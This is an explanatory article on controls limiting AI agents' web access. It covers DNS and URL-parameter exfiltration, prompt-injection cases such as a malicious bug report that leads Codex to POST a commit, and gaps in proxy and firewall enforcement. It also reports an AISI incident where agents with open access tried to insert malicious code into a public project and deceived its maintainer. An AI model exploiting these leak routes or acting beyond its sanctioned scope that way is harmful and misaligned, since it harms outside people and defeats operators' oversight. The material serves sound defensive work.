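# Egress tiers, rate caps and content filters: controls on what an AI agent can reach on the web

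## What an AI agent sends and fetches over the web, and why it is limited

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model (LLM) chooses the next step of a task and other programs carry it out, for example by running code, reading files or opening web pages. The model then uses the results to choose the next step. Much of this work requires web access. A coding agent downloads software packages, a research agent opens articles, and a shopping assistant fills in order forms. The same connection can carry private data out, bring harmful material in, and let an agent's mistakes affect other people's systems. Egress tiers, rate caps and content filters are controls that operators place around the model to limit these risks. "Egress" means traffic that leaves an environment, in this case the one where the agent runs.

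That environment is usually a sandbox, an isolated space with limited access to files and the network. The model often runs elsewhere, on its provider's servers, and produces only text. A separate program reads that text and sends any request, so an operator can block the request whatever the model wrote.

### The path of one request

A user might ask an agent to summarize a news article. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that many such systems follow: the model writes some intermediate reasoning, then a tool call, and pauses until the tool's output comes back. A tool call is a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and its arguments, such as a "fetch" tool and the article's address. A program around the model parses this text and starts the tool in the sandbox.

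The tool first has to turn the host name, the part of the address that identifies the site, into a numerical address. It sends a query to a Domain Name System (DNS) server called a resolver, which passes the query on to the site's name server if it has no stored answer. A message therefore leaves the sandbox before the tool contacts the site itself. Whoever runs a domain's name server can read the names looked up under that domain, so a program under an attacker's influence can leak a stolen password by looking up a name that begins with it under the attacker's domain. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends restricting DNS lookups to designated resolvers for this reason.

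Next the tool connects to the numerical address and sets up encryption with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the "https" in web addresses. The site presents a certificate for its host name, and the two sides agree on keys. Someone watching the connection can still see the destination and the volume of traffic, and usually the host name too, because the opening message normally carries it unencrypted. They can't see which page is requested or what it contains. To inspect those, an operator has to route outbound requests through an intermediate server, called a proxy, and decrypt the traffic there.

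The tool sends a request through the encrypted connection using HTTP, the web's standard protocol. The request has a method, which specifies the kind of operation, and a path, which identifies the resource on the site and often ends with parameters after a question mark. It also has headers and sometimes a body containing data. The GET method requests a page, while POST submits something, such as a completed form or a file, in the body. The server may reply with the page, an error, or a redirect to another address. If it sends a redirect, the tool commonly repeats the whole procedure for the new address without the model making a new decision.

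Finally, the program converts the reply into text and adds it to the model's context, the single sequence from which the model produces its next output. That sequence also contains the user's request and the operator's instructions. Lan and colleagues call this "context flattening", in which a stranger's web page appears alongside instructions that are supposed to have authority over it, and the model has limited means of keeping them apart. Many assistants also preview links automatically, which adds page titles and metadata that the user never sees to the context.

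### How a request for a page carries data out

*GET*, a section of the HTTP standard (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), defines a GET request as a request for the transfer of a current representation of a resource. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft from the IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, lists GET as "safe" and POST as potentially not. "Safe" here means only that the sender is not asking the server to change anything, and it does not cover what the sender reveals by making the request.

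The IETF gives a GET for `/feed?q=foo&limit=10&sort=-published` as an example of a common query. The requester chooses the text after `q=`, so if a program replaces "foo" with a secret key, the server receives the key. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (Spânu and Shadwell, 2026) points out that websites commonly log the URLs that visitors request, so an attacker can get the key by reading the log. This works even if the page doesn't exist, because a server can log a request that it answers with an error. It also works without anyone clicking a link, because an application sends a GET in the background when it loads an embedded image or previews a link. A URL can't hold unlimited text, but a password or a home address fits easily.

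Data leaks through image addresses are about as old as chatbots that display web images. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, says its author reported such a leak to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023, and that Microsoft applied a fix that May. In December, Willison (2023) described the ChatGPT version in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. An attacker's text could get the model to write an image reference with private data encoded in the address, and displaying the image sent the data out. OpenAI had just added a check before display. Because loading an image uses a GET request, a rule that lets an agent send only GET requests leaves this channel open, even though it removes the ordinary way of submitting a form or uploading a file.

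### Prompt injection and OpenAI's bug report

When an agent sends a secret to a stranger, the cause is typically prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the agent reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's conversation. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), it is enough to be able to place content somewhere in the agent's environment, such as in a web page, an email or a database record.

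OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a documentation page for the coding agent Codex, gives an example of data theft. A user asks Codex to fix a problem and gives it the address of a bug report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The report looks ordinary: it says that a script causes an error and asks the reader to run a one-line command and supply the output. The command sends the most recent commit (the last recorded change to the user's code) to an outside server in a POST request. Codex fetches the report and runs the command, and the attacker receives the data. OpenAI describes the loss as the last commit message, though the command would normally output the changed lines of code too.

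No step in this chain requires a conventional software flaw, because Codex had permission to read the report, run commands and use the network. Security engineers have long called this pattern the confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models are a particularly bad case. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack in which a database executes text that a visitor typed into a form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep instructions and data apart. An LLM only predicts what comes next in a text and has no such division, so David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Gavish (2026), of Google's security staff,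 is hardly more hopeful, writing in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not the kind of problem that one solves and moves on from.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses in a public archive for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases, checked the matches, and confirmed prompt injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one in 124,000. Cases from two internet-scanning services brought the total to about 15,300 injections, some 70% of them in parts of the page that a browser does not display. Site owners wrote many of them to keep AI systems away from their content or to detect such systems. When the researchers fed such pages to 13 models in 5,200 trials, the models followed the injected instructions in at most 8% of cases, and far less often when the page kept its HTML structure.

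These figures probably understate the danger from a determined attacker, because a search for stock phrases misses attacks that are worded differently. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an injection from 2025 that reads like a routine office email about restructuring, with a request to submit an employee's details to a "compliance validation system". The injection worked half the time in testing.

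### Four harms

The harm in the bug report is exfiltration, the sending of private data to a party that should not have it. What an attacker can gain depends on what the agent can read. NVIDIA notes that developers' machines often hold access tokens, login keys for other systems and valuable source code, and an office assistant may have access to a whole mailbox. OpenAI describes the attack as combining a source, which is a way to influence the agent, with a sink, which is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link. The attack needs both, and an agent that reads the web always has a source, so much of the practical defence consists of limiting the sink.

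The second harm comes from what the agent fetches. OpenAI's list of risks includes malware, code with vulnerabilities, and content with restrictive licences. A coding agent that installs a poisoned package does damage even if no data leaves. Google scanned an archive of public web pages and found, among many pranks and attempts at self-promotion, instructions to delete all the files on the user's machine. Most of these looked like experiments by individual site owners, and Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to succeed. But detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

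An agent can also act on outside systems without authority. With a logged-in browser or a payment tool, it can place an order, publish a comment or delete a record. David C puts the worst case at whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. An agent can send the same requests without an attacker if it misreads its task or pursues it further than its operators intended. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions an OpenAI model that got out of its confinement in July 2026. Agents already reach pages where such actions matter. DataDome, a firm that sells bot protection, reported that AI agent traffic rose 41.5% in the third quarter of 2026 and that Meta's Muse reached sensitive online forms (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*). Restricting an agent to GET requests reduces this harm but doesn't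 remove it, because some sites ignore the convention that GET requests shouldn't change anything. For example, some confirmation links in emails take effect as soon as anything opens them.

The last harm is excessive load or cost, which even innocent work can cause. Lupa.cz's *AI agenti zaplavují internet* quotes Václav Skála of the Czech hosting company vshosting, who asked the AI search service Perplexity to suggest a gift from a simple online shop. Perplexity sent about 20 requests at once, whereas a person would have clicked from page to page and read something on each. Bots also open obscure pages that few customers visit, which the server has to generate afresh because it has no stored copy. When one shop switched off its bot protection for twelve days, its server needed twelve processor cores instead of the usual five.

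Larger sites have similar complaints. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, says bots caused most of the 50% rise in its bandwidth use since January 2024. Hackaday's *How Film Industry Data Website The-Numbers.com Got Mauled By Bots* (2026) describes a site that went mostly offline for a few months under automated traffic, a good part of it from bots serving prediction markets. Not all of this traffic comes from agents. According to figures in Osmonbekov, crawlers that collect training data still make up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, although traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year. That growth rate comes from a security vendor and gives little indication of absolute volume.

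The agent's operator bears costs too. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in a widely used list of risks in LLM applications, covers excessive and uncontrolled use of a model, which can degrade a service or run up large bills. A hostile site can cause this deliberately. One page Google found contains an instruction that lures AI readers to a second page, which streams text without end.

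### An old practice with a new kind of sender

Network administrators restricted outbound traffic long before AI agents existed. Spitler's *Egress Filtering as a Good Neighbor Practice* traces one form of this to RFC 2267, an internet technical document from January 1998. The RFC proposed that internet providers drop outgoing traffic with an illegitimate source address, to defend against attacks that flood a server with connection requests. The filter protected other people's networks from traffic leaving one's own, much as a limit on an agent's request rate does now.

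Companies also filter by destination to protect themselves. VandenBrink (2014), in *Egress Filtering?*, advised them to list the outbound traffic they know is good and deny the rest, since nobody can list everything bad on the internet. When managers replied that they trusted their staff, he answered that they could not trust the malware on their staff's machines or every link their staff might click. Nearly the same argument applies to AI agents.

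An office computer runs a fairly stable set of programs, and an administrator can learn where each one needs to connect. A coding agent writes and runs new programs in the middle of a task, often with all the permissions of its user. The application around the model can check a tool call before it starts, but NVIDIA explains that once the call launches another process, the application cannot see what that process does. Effective limits therefore have to be set in the operating system or the network. Another difference is that malware needs a flaw or a deceived person to get executed, whereas a sentence on a web page may be enough to redirect an agent. Asking a human to approve each action helps less than one might hope, because people who see many such requests start to approve them without reading them. David C therefore favours safeguards that do not rely on an LLM and that constrain what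 the system can do.

An egress tier is a named level of outbound access, from none to the open internet, that determines where an agent may send requests and what kinds it may send. A rate cap is an upper limit on how much the agent may do in a given time, measured in requests, data, tokens (the units of text a model processes) or open connections. A content filter examines outgoing and incoming material and blocks, redacts or flags anything that breaks a rule. In the case of the bug report, a tier that excludes the attacker's server prevents the theft. A rate cap does not, because one small request is within any workable limit. A filter prevents it only if it recognises the commit as private, which is harder than comparing a host name with a list.

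## Egress tiers and what each one lets an agent reach

An egress tier defines which destinations an agent may contact, which operations it may perform there, and during which phase of the work. A tier for a coding agent might allow downloads from two package registries while a script prepares the sandbox, and no network access afterwards. Most products offer a few preset levels for destinations, but fewer let the operator restrict operations or set separate rules for each phase.

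Permitted destinations are usually set by an allowlist, a list of the only hosts the agent may contact. The same entry can match different hosts in different products. GitHub Agentic Workflows runs AI agents on automated jobs in a code repository. According to GitHub's *Network Permissions*, an entry for `example.com` there also admits every subdomain, such as `files.example.com`. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, a guide to sandboxes for agents that customers build on Anthropic's platform, describes a stricter rule, under which `example.com` matches only that exact host and `*.example.com` matches its subdomains but not `example.com` itself.

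Products also differ in which list takes priority when an address is on both an allowlist and a denylist, a list of forbidden destinations. GitHub blocks the address, while E2B, a company that provides sandboxes for running agents' code, allows it. An operator who copies rules from one product to another may therefore allow access to hosts they meant to block.

### The ladder from no access to the open internet

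The names vary, but the same five steps recur: no access, the provider's own services, package registries, a custom allowlist and the open internet.

With no network access, an agent can edit the files already in its sandbox and run programs that need nothing from outside. That is enough for much programming work, including fixing a bug and running the tests, provided someone has already installed the project's dependencies (the outside packages its code relies on). An injected command to send data to a stranger's server fails because the sandbox has no route there.

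"No access" normally refers only to the sandbox's own network. In the cloud version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, GitHub operations go through a separate proxy at every access level. Connectors, which link the agent to other online services, send their traffic through Anthropic's servers. If a connector can send messages, the agent can use it to send data out even when the sandbox's network is off.

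The next tier allows access only to services that the product needs. In Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the lowest level is "Connections access only". It lets the agent clone repositories from GitHub and GitLab and open or update pull requests, which are proposed code changes for others to review. AWS describes this as the minimum Kiro's sandbox needs to function. The agent can submit finished work at this level, but it can also write text that other people will see, and anyone can read a public repository. Anthropic's GitHub proxy reduces this exposure by refusing API requests for any repository that the user has not attached to the session. The proxy also keeps the user's real login token outside the sandbox. It does not limit which branches of an attached repository the agent can change.

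A provider can also supply web pages itself. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the settings the company uses internally, which restrict web search to OpenAI's cache. The agent reads a stored copy of each page, so it should not be able to send data to the site's owner by hiding it in the URL of a live request.

Package registries are public libraries of reusable code, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Access to them lets the agent install a missing dependency, then build and test the project. It also exposes the agent to code from strangers, some of which runs as soon as the agent installs it. GitHub lets an operator allow registries by "ecosystem", a named group of hosts for one programming language or tool, so a Python project doesn't need access to JavaScript packages.

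With a custom allowlist, the operator names the hosts, perhaps a company's internal database service or a documentation site. A list with one internal host exposes less than any package preset, but a list with one large file-sharing site may expose much more. Anthropic notes that in its agent platform's limited mode, the list also controls which pages the agent's search and fetch tools can return. If an operator adds a host for those tools, code in the sandbox can also reach it and send any kind of request, including requests that write data to the site.

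Open access suits work for which nobody can list the sites in advance, such as general research. Anthropic warns that the agent can post data, submit forms and create accounts, that its commands run without anyone's approval by default, and that any file or credential in the sandbox can leave it. Anthropic adds that an agent may try another way after a site blocks its request, and that model behaviour is "not a security control". Its unrestricted mode still has a general safety blocklist, but sites not on the list remain reachable. OpenAI's internal settings are stricter. They allow expected destinations, block unwanted ones and require approval for unfamiliar domains. The agent can still reach unusual sites with approval, but people have more requests to read.

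### Levels and defaults in current products

The table compares six systems. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)* describes one of them, an agent that does site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. The agent can query databases and run commands on a customer's infrastructure if the customer grants it permission.

| System | Levels | Starting level | Notable conditions |
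|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Codex cloud | Off, or on with None, Common dependencies or All | Off while the agent works | Optional restriction to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS; setup scripts have full access |
| Anthropic: Claude Code cloud environments | None, Limited, Full | Limited, with package managers allowed | GitHub and connector traffic takes separate routes |
| GitHub: Agentic Workflows | No access, `defaults`, or selected domains and ecosystems | `defaults`, which covers basic infrastructure such as certificates and common package mirrors | Entries include all subdomains |
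| Kiro | Connections access only, Common dependencies, Open internet, or a custom list | No stated default | The lowest level still reaches GitHub and GitLab |
| Microsoft: Azure SRE Agent (preview) | Unrestricted, Limited, Full VNet | Unrestricted | Connector traffic stays outside the customer's network |
| E2B | On, off, or allow and deny lists | On | Allow rules override deny rules |

The labels are a poor guide to what an agent can reach. "None" means no network in Claude Code, but in Codex it means an empty allowlist to which the operator then adds domains. "Full VNet" sends all the agent's traffic through the customer's own virtual network in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, so the agent's reach depends on the customer's firewall. If that firewall lets everything through, the agent has open access, though its traffic is better logged. Microsoft also offers switches that let package, code-host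 and other traffic bypass the virtual network, and it tells customers to treat them as a transitional aid.

Vendors also rename their levels. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, an earlier version of the Claude Code guide, listed the levels None, Trusted, Full and Custom. Anthropic has since merged Trusted and Custom into Limited, and an old Custom environment whose list contained a bare asterisk now appears as Full. The environment's reach is unchanged, but the new label describes it more accurately.

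The default matters most to operators who never open the settings page. Under a closed default, a download that needs missing access fails, and somebody has to decide whether to permit it. GitHub makes that decision easier in Copilot cloud agent, a separate product that writes code and proposes changes. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that made the request. A maintainer can then allow that one host instead of switching the firewall off.

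An open default gives no such warning before something goes wrong, because it blocks no requests. Open access can also return by accident. E2B lets developers replace the network rules of a running sandbox, and an update with no rules clears every restriction the developer set when creating the sandbox.

E2B has a reasonable case for an open default. It sells general-purpose sandboxes and cannot know which hosts its customers' programs need, so a closed default would break many programs on their first run. Microsoft's case is weaker. It calls the agent's permissions within Azure the primary security boundary, and those do limit what the agent can change. But an agent that can read a sensitive database needs no further Azure permission to send the contents to a stranger over an open network. Microsoft names exfiltration as a reason for network controls and recommends Full VNet for production,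 yet a new agent starts at Unrestricted.

Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, has a sandbox tool that prompts users to choose a network preset: Open, Balanced or Locked Down. The prompt appears when someone who hasn't yet picked a preset starts a sandbox in an interactive terminal. Balanced blocks everything except a baseline list that includes package managers, code hosts and cloud services.

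Closed defaults can also backfire, because someone whose build keeps breaking may select "All" to stop the errors. OpenAI acknowledges that finding the right domains can take trial and error. GitHub advises starting from its basic defaults and adding what the work requires. OpenAI's more recent advice, in *智能体互联网访问*, the Chinese edition of its Codex guide, is to start with a preset that works and narrow it as needed. This gets a project running sooner, but the narrowing is easy to forget because an unused permission, unlike a blocked request, causes no error. GitHub's order seems safer where the operator can tolerate a few failed runs.

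### Access that ends when setup ends

Coding agents often need the internet most at the start, when they install dependencies. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how Codex cloud handles this with a "two-phase runtime model". Setup has network access, and the agent then works offline unless the user enables access.

According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex creates a container, which is a type of sandbox, copies the user's repository into it, and runs a setup script with internet access. It applies the user's internet settings for the agent only after the script has run, and then lets the model start running commands. Before the model starts, Codex also removes stored secrets, such as the password for a private package registry. Ordinary environment variables, which are named values that programs can read, remain for the whole task, so the agent can read a key that someone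 saved as a variable instead of a secret.

The design is useful because a setup script is fixed text. No model reads bug reports or web pages during setup, so instructions planted in them cannot redirect one. By the time the agent reads such material, it no longer has access to the network or the secrets.

Setup still requires trusting other people's code. For common package managers, Codex can install a project's dependencies automatically, and a malicious package could then run with full internet access while the secrets are present. An agent working offline can also add a package to the project's dependency list, and if a reviewer accepts the change, the next task's setup may install that package with the network on. Reviewers therefore have reason to check new dependencies with particular care, even when the agent itself had no internet access.

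In Claude Code, the access level also covers setup, so a setup script that installs packages fails when the level is None. Running sessions follow a changed level within about a minute, so a user can install packages under Limited and then switch to None by hand. Copilot cloud agent's firewall does not apply to the setup steps that a repository's owners configure, which gives a result like Codex's. Microsoft lets customers build packages into the agent's disk image in advance, which removes one reason for giving the agent access to registries.

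### Reading and writing as separate permissions

The Codex setting that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests is a tier defined by operation. HEAD requests only the headers that a GET would return, and OPTIONS requests a list of the methods a server supports. The setting blocks POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE, which normally submit, replace, modify or remove data. It would make the command in OpenAI's bug-report example fail even at "All", because the command sends the stolen commit by POST. Data hidden in the address of a GET request would still get out.

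An HTTP request's method only roughly indicates what the request does. Git, the standard tool for tracking code changes, normally uses a POST request when it downloads from a repository over HTTPS, so a rule that blocks POST requests can block harmless downloads. Enforcing such a rule on encrypted traffic also requires a proxy that decrypts the requests.

HTTP methods are even less helpful for an agent that operates a browser. Clicking a button may send a GET, a POST or nothing, and a page may need POST requests just to display its contents. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's design, which limits the agent according to what it does on the page. Each task has two sets of origins. An origin is roughly one website, as defined by the browser's security rules. The agent may take in content from read-only origins, and may also click and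 type on read-writable ones.

Suppose a user asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe. The recipe site would be read-only, while the shop would be readable and writable because the agent has to fill a cart. Someone might hide an instruction in the recipe for the agent to open the user's webmail and forward a message. The agent could not act on the webmail site, because that site would be neither readable nor writable. The browser can also withhold frames from other sites, such as advertisements, from the model if their origins are not readable.

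A fixed tier depends on an administrator's list, whereas in Chrome's design a component that Parker calls a gating function decides which sites are relevant to each task. This component does not see untrusted web content, so a malicious page cannot influence it directly. But when the agent tries to visit a new site, a variant of Google's "User Alignment Critic", a model built on Gemini, checks whether the site is relevant. The boundary therefore depends partly on a model's judgement, which allows errors about relevance that comparison with a list does not.

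The split also leaves two ways for data to leak. The model could put private data in the address of a read-only page, so Google adds a fixed rule that limits model-written addresses to known, public URLs. Data can also pass from any readable site to a writable one. Shopping requires this, but the split gives no protection if an attacker can read what the agent types on the writable site, as might happen on a forum. Chrome tries to get the user's confirmation before sensitive steps such as payments and messages.

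Parker writes that Google initially implemented a simpler version of this design that tracks only the read-writable set, because it was hard to find the right balance without seeing how the restrictions affected users' tasks. The post gives no figures on how often the full design or the simpler version blocks an attack or interrupts a legitimate task.

### Why broad presets are weaker than they look

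OpenAI's "Common dependencies" preset contains 71 domains, and Kiro's preset of the same name contains the same 71 plus two Amazon domains. The server in OpenAI's bug-report example is on neither list, so either preset would have stopped that theft. But an attacker who knows which preset an agent uses can pick a destination that the preset allows.

This is possible because a host name identifies who runs a server, and on many servers the content comes from other people. Both presets include github.com, where anyone can open an account and publish code, and package registries also take submissions from the public. Listing a site as "allowed" means roughly that developers often need it, not that someone has checked its content.

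The package-manager option in Claude Code also allows `*.amazonaws.com`, which matches addresses across Amazon's cloud. Software projects keep downloads there, but Amazon's customers, who can include attackers, get storage addresses under the same domain. The list also includes wildcard entries for Google's programming interfaces and Cloudflare's storage service, and an address at the monitoring company Datadog for receiving logs. The preset makes most builds work, but it is a good deal weaker as a barrier to exfiltration than the word "Limited" suggests.

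Anthropic's own agent platform is more selective. Its package-manager option lists individual hosts for ten groups of sites, including Python, Rust and Ubuntu, and has no wildcard for a cloud provider. GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket are still on the list, so the problem of unrelated publishers remains. E2B warns of a similar problem with large content-delivery and storage services, where many sites share the same machines and allowing one host name can also open others at the same endpoint.

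Operators can narrow such entries in several ways. GitHub lets Copilot's administrators allow a single path, so that an agent can reach `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/` but not `project-2` on the same host. Agentic Workflows also offers path rules if the operator turns on decryption. Anthropic's proxy similarly narrows access to GitHub by restricting it to attached repositories. An organisation can also run its own package server and allow only that. This removes unrelated publishers from the network rule, but someone must then decide which packages to copy.

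Agentic Workflows warns operators who list `pypi.org` by itself and recommends the `python` group instead, because groups are easier to maintain. A stale list breaks builds. But whoever maintains the group also decides what the agent can reach. OpenAI updates its preset in response to feedback, and Anthropic reserves the right to change its package-manager hosts, so an operator's tier can grow without the operator changing a setting.

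### What agents did with an open tier in July 2026

The clearest public record of agents misusing open access is *Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. It covers a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent tries to solve a security challenge. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. To measure the most the models could do, it gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

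AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July. They were aimed at real people and organisations outside the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent showing sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it thought the margin was narrow in several cases because the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

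Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run. That implies nine affected runs out of 43 for Mythos 5 and one out of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining five models had no recorded actions in a combined 44 runs. These proportions should not be read as failure rates, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity. The open network connected the runs, as one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

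The agents used access that AISI had deliberately granted, partly so that they could download tools, and none of them broke out of its sandbox. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and says it did not reconsider it quickly enough as capabilities advanced. It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert.

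The test shows that capable models can use an open tier for purposes their operators did not intend, even when no attacker has planted instructions. It cannot show how much of the behaviour was due to the tier, because AISI did not run the same challenge with a narrower one and the classifiers were off throughout. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its intended scope, but similar behaviour also appeared in runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the open internet in this way, and it is still unsure when they understood that their actions were real. The results provide little evidence about how often a commercial agent with its usual filters would behave similarly.

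A package preset would probably have prevented only part of this. The agents also used a file-transfer service, which such a preset could have blocked. But the attempt on the software project was made on GitHub, which the Codex, Claude Code and Kiro presets all allow. Blocking that attempt would have required limiting the agent's operations, as Codex does with its restriction to three methods, or limiting which repositories it could contact. AISI says it already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It is now adding them to its cyber ranges, and staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

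## How a tier is enforced on the network, and where enforcement fails

An operator could write an egress tier into the model's instructions, for example by telling it to open only pages on three named sites. This takes almost no effort, and a model will often comply. But the rule is then in the same context as every page the agent reads, and an attacker can write text on one of those pages to override it.

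### Rules in the prompt and rules in a proxy

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how often models break a written rule of this kind, though it tested access to tools rather than websites. Uppala collected 507 tool descriptions for services such as Stripe and Slack, in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) format, a standard way for agents to find and call outside tools. Each tool belonged to an area such as payments or analytics, and each agent had permission for one area. Uppala wrote 200 tasks that tempt an agent to use a tool outside its area. In one, a user claiming to be the chief financial officer orders an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000.

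Three models attempted every task under three conditions. When given all the tools and no guidance, they chose an unauthorised one in 48.5% of tasks (Qwen 2.5 7B), 66% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 68.5% (Claude Haiku 4.5). Uppala next added a prompt that named every permitted tool and prohibited the rest, and the rates fell to 37%, 4% and 11.5%. In the last condition, a proxy removed the unauthorised tools from the list before the model saw it. The rate was then zero for all three by design, because the list contains only permitted tools and the proxy checks each call again in case the model names another.

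The other figures need more caution. Uppala's setup forced the models to call some tool, so they could not decline a suspicious request. In a follow-up, Uppala let them decline and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the rule in the prompt, Haiku made no call in 99% of these cases, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama, so Haiku's 11.5% in the main test is probably too high for an agent that is free to refuse. Two of the three models are also very small by current standards, and Uppala tried only one prompt template. Still, the same instruction worked well with one model and badly with another, so an operator who swaps the model may weaken the control even if the instruction stays the same.

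The proxy also added little delay, with a median of about 1.5 milliseconds per request in a local test. Uppala estimates that writing out the permissions for 500 tools in the prompt instead would add about 25,000 tokens to every prompt.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, ran a smaller test that does involve web access. They built a concert-ticket assistant with one tool, which fetched whatever URL the model supplied. The server also ran an administrative service that accepted connections only from the same machine, so an outsider could reach it only by getting the assistant to make the request. When the prompt listed the permitted URLs, all seven models refused attackers' chat requests for the administrative address. The researchers then planted a concert review containing a note that the list now included that address. Llama 3.3 70B fetched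 the address in all ten trials. The other six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, never did.

Ten trials per model are weak evidence, especially because the researchers ran them one after another in a single conversation. Even if the trials were independent, an attack that works one time in five would fail all ten about 11% of the time. The newer models seem harder to fool, but an operator can't know in advance which wording will get through. A proxy compares each requested address with a list stored outside the sandbox, and nothing the model reads can change that list. The proxy only helps if every request goes through it.

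### One way out of the sandbox

The obvious way to send an agent's traffic to a proxy is to put the proxy's address in environment variables. *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, by simedw, describes trying this first in a system that runs agents on customers' data. Most download tools and programming libraries follow the variables, but only by convention. A few lines of code can open a connection that ignores them, and a coding agent could write such code in the course of its normal work.

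simedw's second attempt put the sandbox on an internal Docker network with no route to the internet, and connected the proxy to both that network and the outside. This left several gaps. Docker's own DNS resolver still answered queries from the sandbox. The agent could contact anything else on the internal network, and possibly services on the host machine too. Firewall rules for IPv4, the older and more common form of internet address, did nothing about traffic over IPv6.

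In the final version, a firewall lets the sandbox open connections only to the proxy's address and port. It drops DNS queries and other traffic that the proxy doesn't handle. A separate rule protects the host, and IPv6 is off. The environment variables remain as a convenience for software that needs to find the proxy.

A firewall of this kind filters traffic by the addresses, ports and protocols in each packet. It can force traffic through the proxy, but it can't distinguish a download from an upload to the same server. The main drawback is maintenance, since each of simedw's sandboxes has its own set of rules. Programs that need protocols other than HTTP also stop working. This setup works only if the agent lacks administrator rights over the network, because an agent that can edit the firewall can remove it.

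Some products let an operator write a list of domains even when nothing on the network enforces it. In the version of Codex that runs on a user's own machine, the proxy is a separate feature that is off by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands have unrestricted direct access if command network access is on and the proxy is off. If an operator disables the firewall in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, the domain list still determines which links GitHub removes from the agent's written output, but the agent can send requests anywhere.

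### Addresses and DNS lookups

Some of the most damaging destinations are outside the public internet. A sandboxed program may be able to reach services on the same machine, databases on a company's private network, or the metadata service that cloud providers offer to their virtual machines. On Amazon's cloud, this service is available at 169.254.169.254 and can return temporary credentials for the machine's role. If the role has too many permissions, simedw notes, one request to that address can lead to control of the whole account.

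An address rule blocks these ranges by number. Codex's proxy blocks them by default. A wildcard in the allowlist doesn't override the block, so an operator who needs a local service has to list it explicitly. Such a rule would have stopped the fetches in the ticket experiment even after the planted review had misled the model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend this rule, and also recommend that administrative services require a login instead of trusting any request from inside the network.

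IP addresses are an unreliable way to identify public websites. One address at a large hosting service may serve thousands of unrelated sites, and a site's address can change from one hour to the next. A firewall that translates a list of domains into addresses only once, at startup, will gradually start blocking sites it should allow and may allow addresses that now belong to someone else. OpenAI supplies an example firewall for containers and warns operators who rely on it for domain rules to add their own way to refresh the addresses.

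A DNS lookup can itself carry a secret to the owner of a domain, so simedw removed DNS from the sandbox entirely. The agent gives the proxy a host name, and the proxy looks it up. If the proxy checks the name against the allowlist first, it won't send a lookup for an attacker's domain. This setup causes some trouble with programs that try to resolve names themselves. Claude Code, for example, needed a setting to make it leave lookups to the proxy.

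Moving the lookup to the proxy also helps against DNS rebinding, in which a domain's owner changes its address between the check and the connection. The filter looks up the name and gets a public address, but the program then looks it up again and connects to a private one. simedw's proxy prevents this by looking up the name once, checking the address and connecting to that same address. Codex makes what OpenAI calls a "best-effort" check, which blocks names that resolve to private addresses or fail to resolve. OpenAI says this reduces the risk of rebinding but doesn't eliminate it, and advises operators who expect hostile DNS to add controls at a lower layer.

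A DNS filter is a weak barrier on its own because it checks only the names a program looks up, not the connections it makes. A program that already has an IP address can bypass the filter by connecting without a lookup.

### Host names in the TLS handshake

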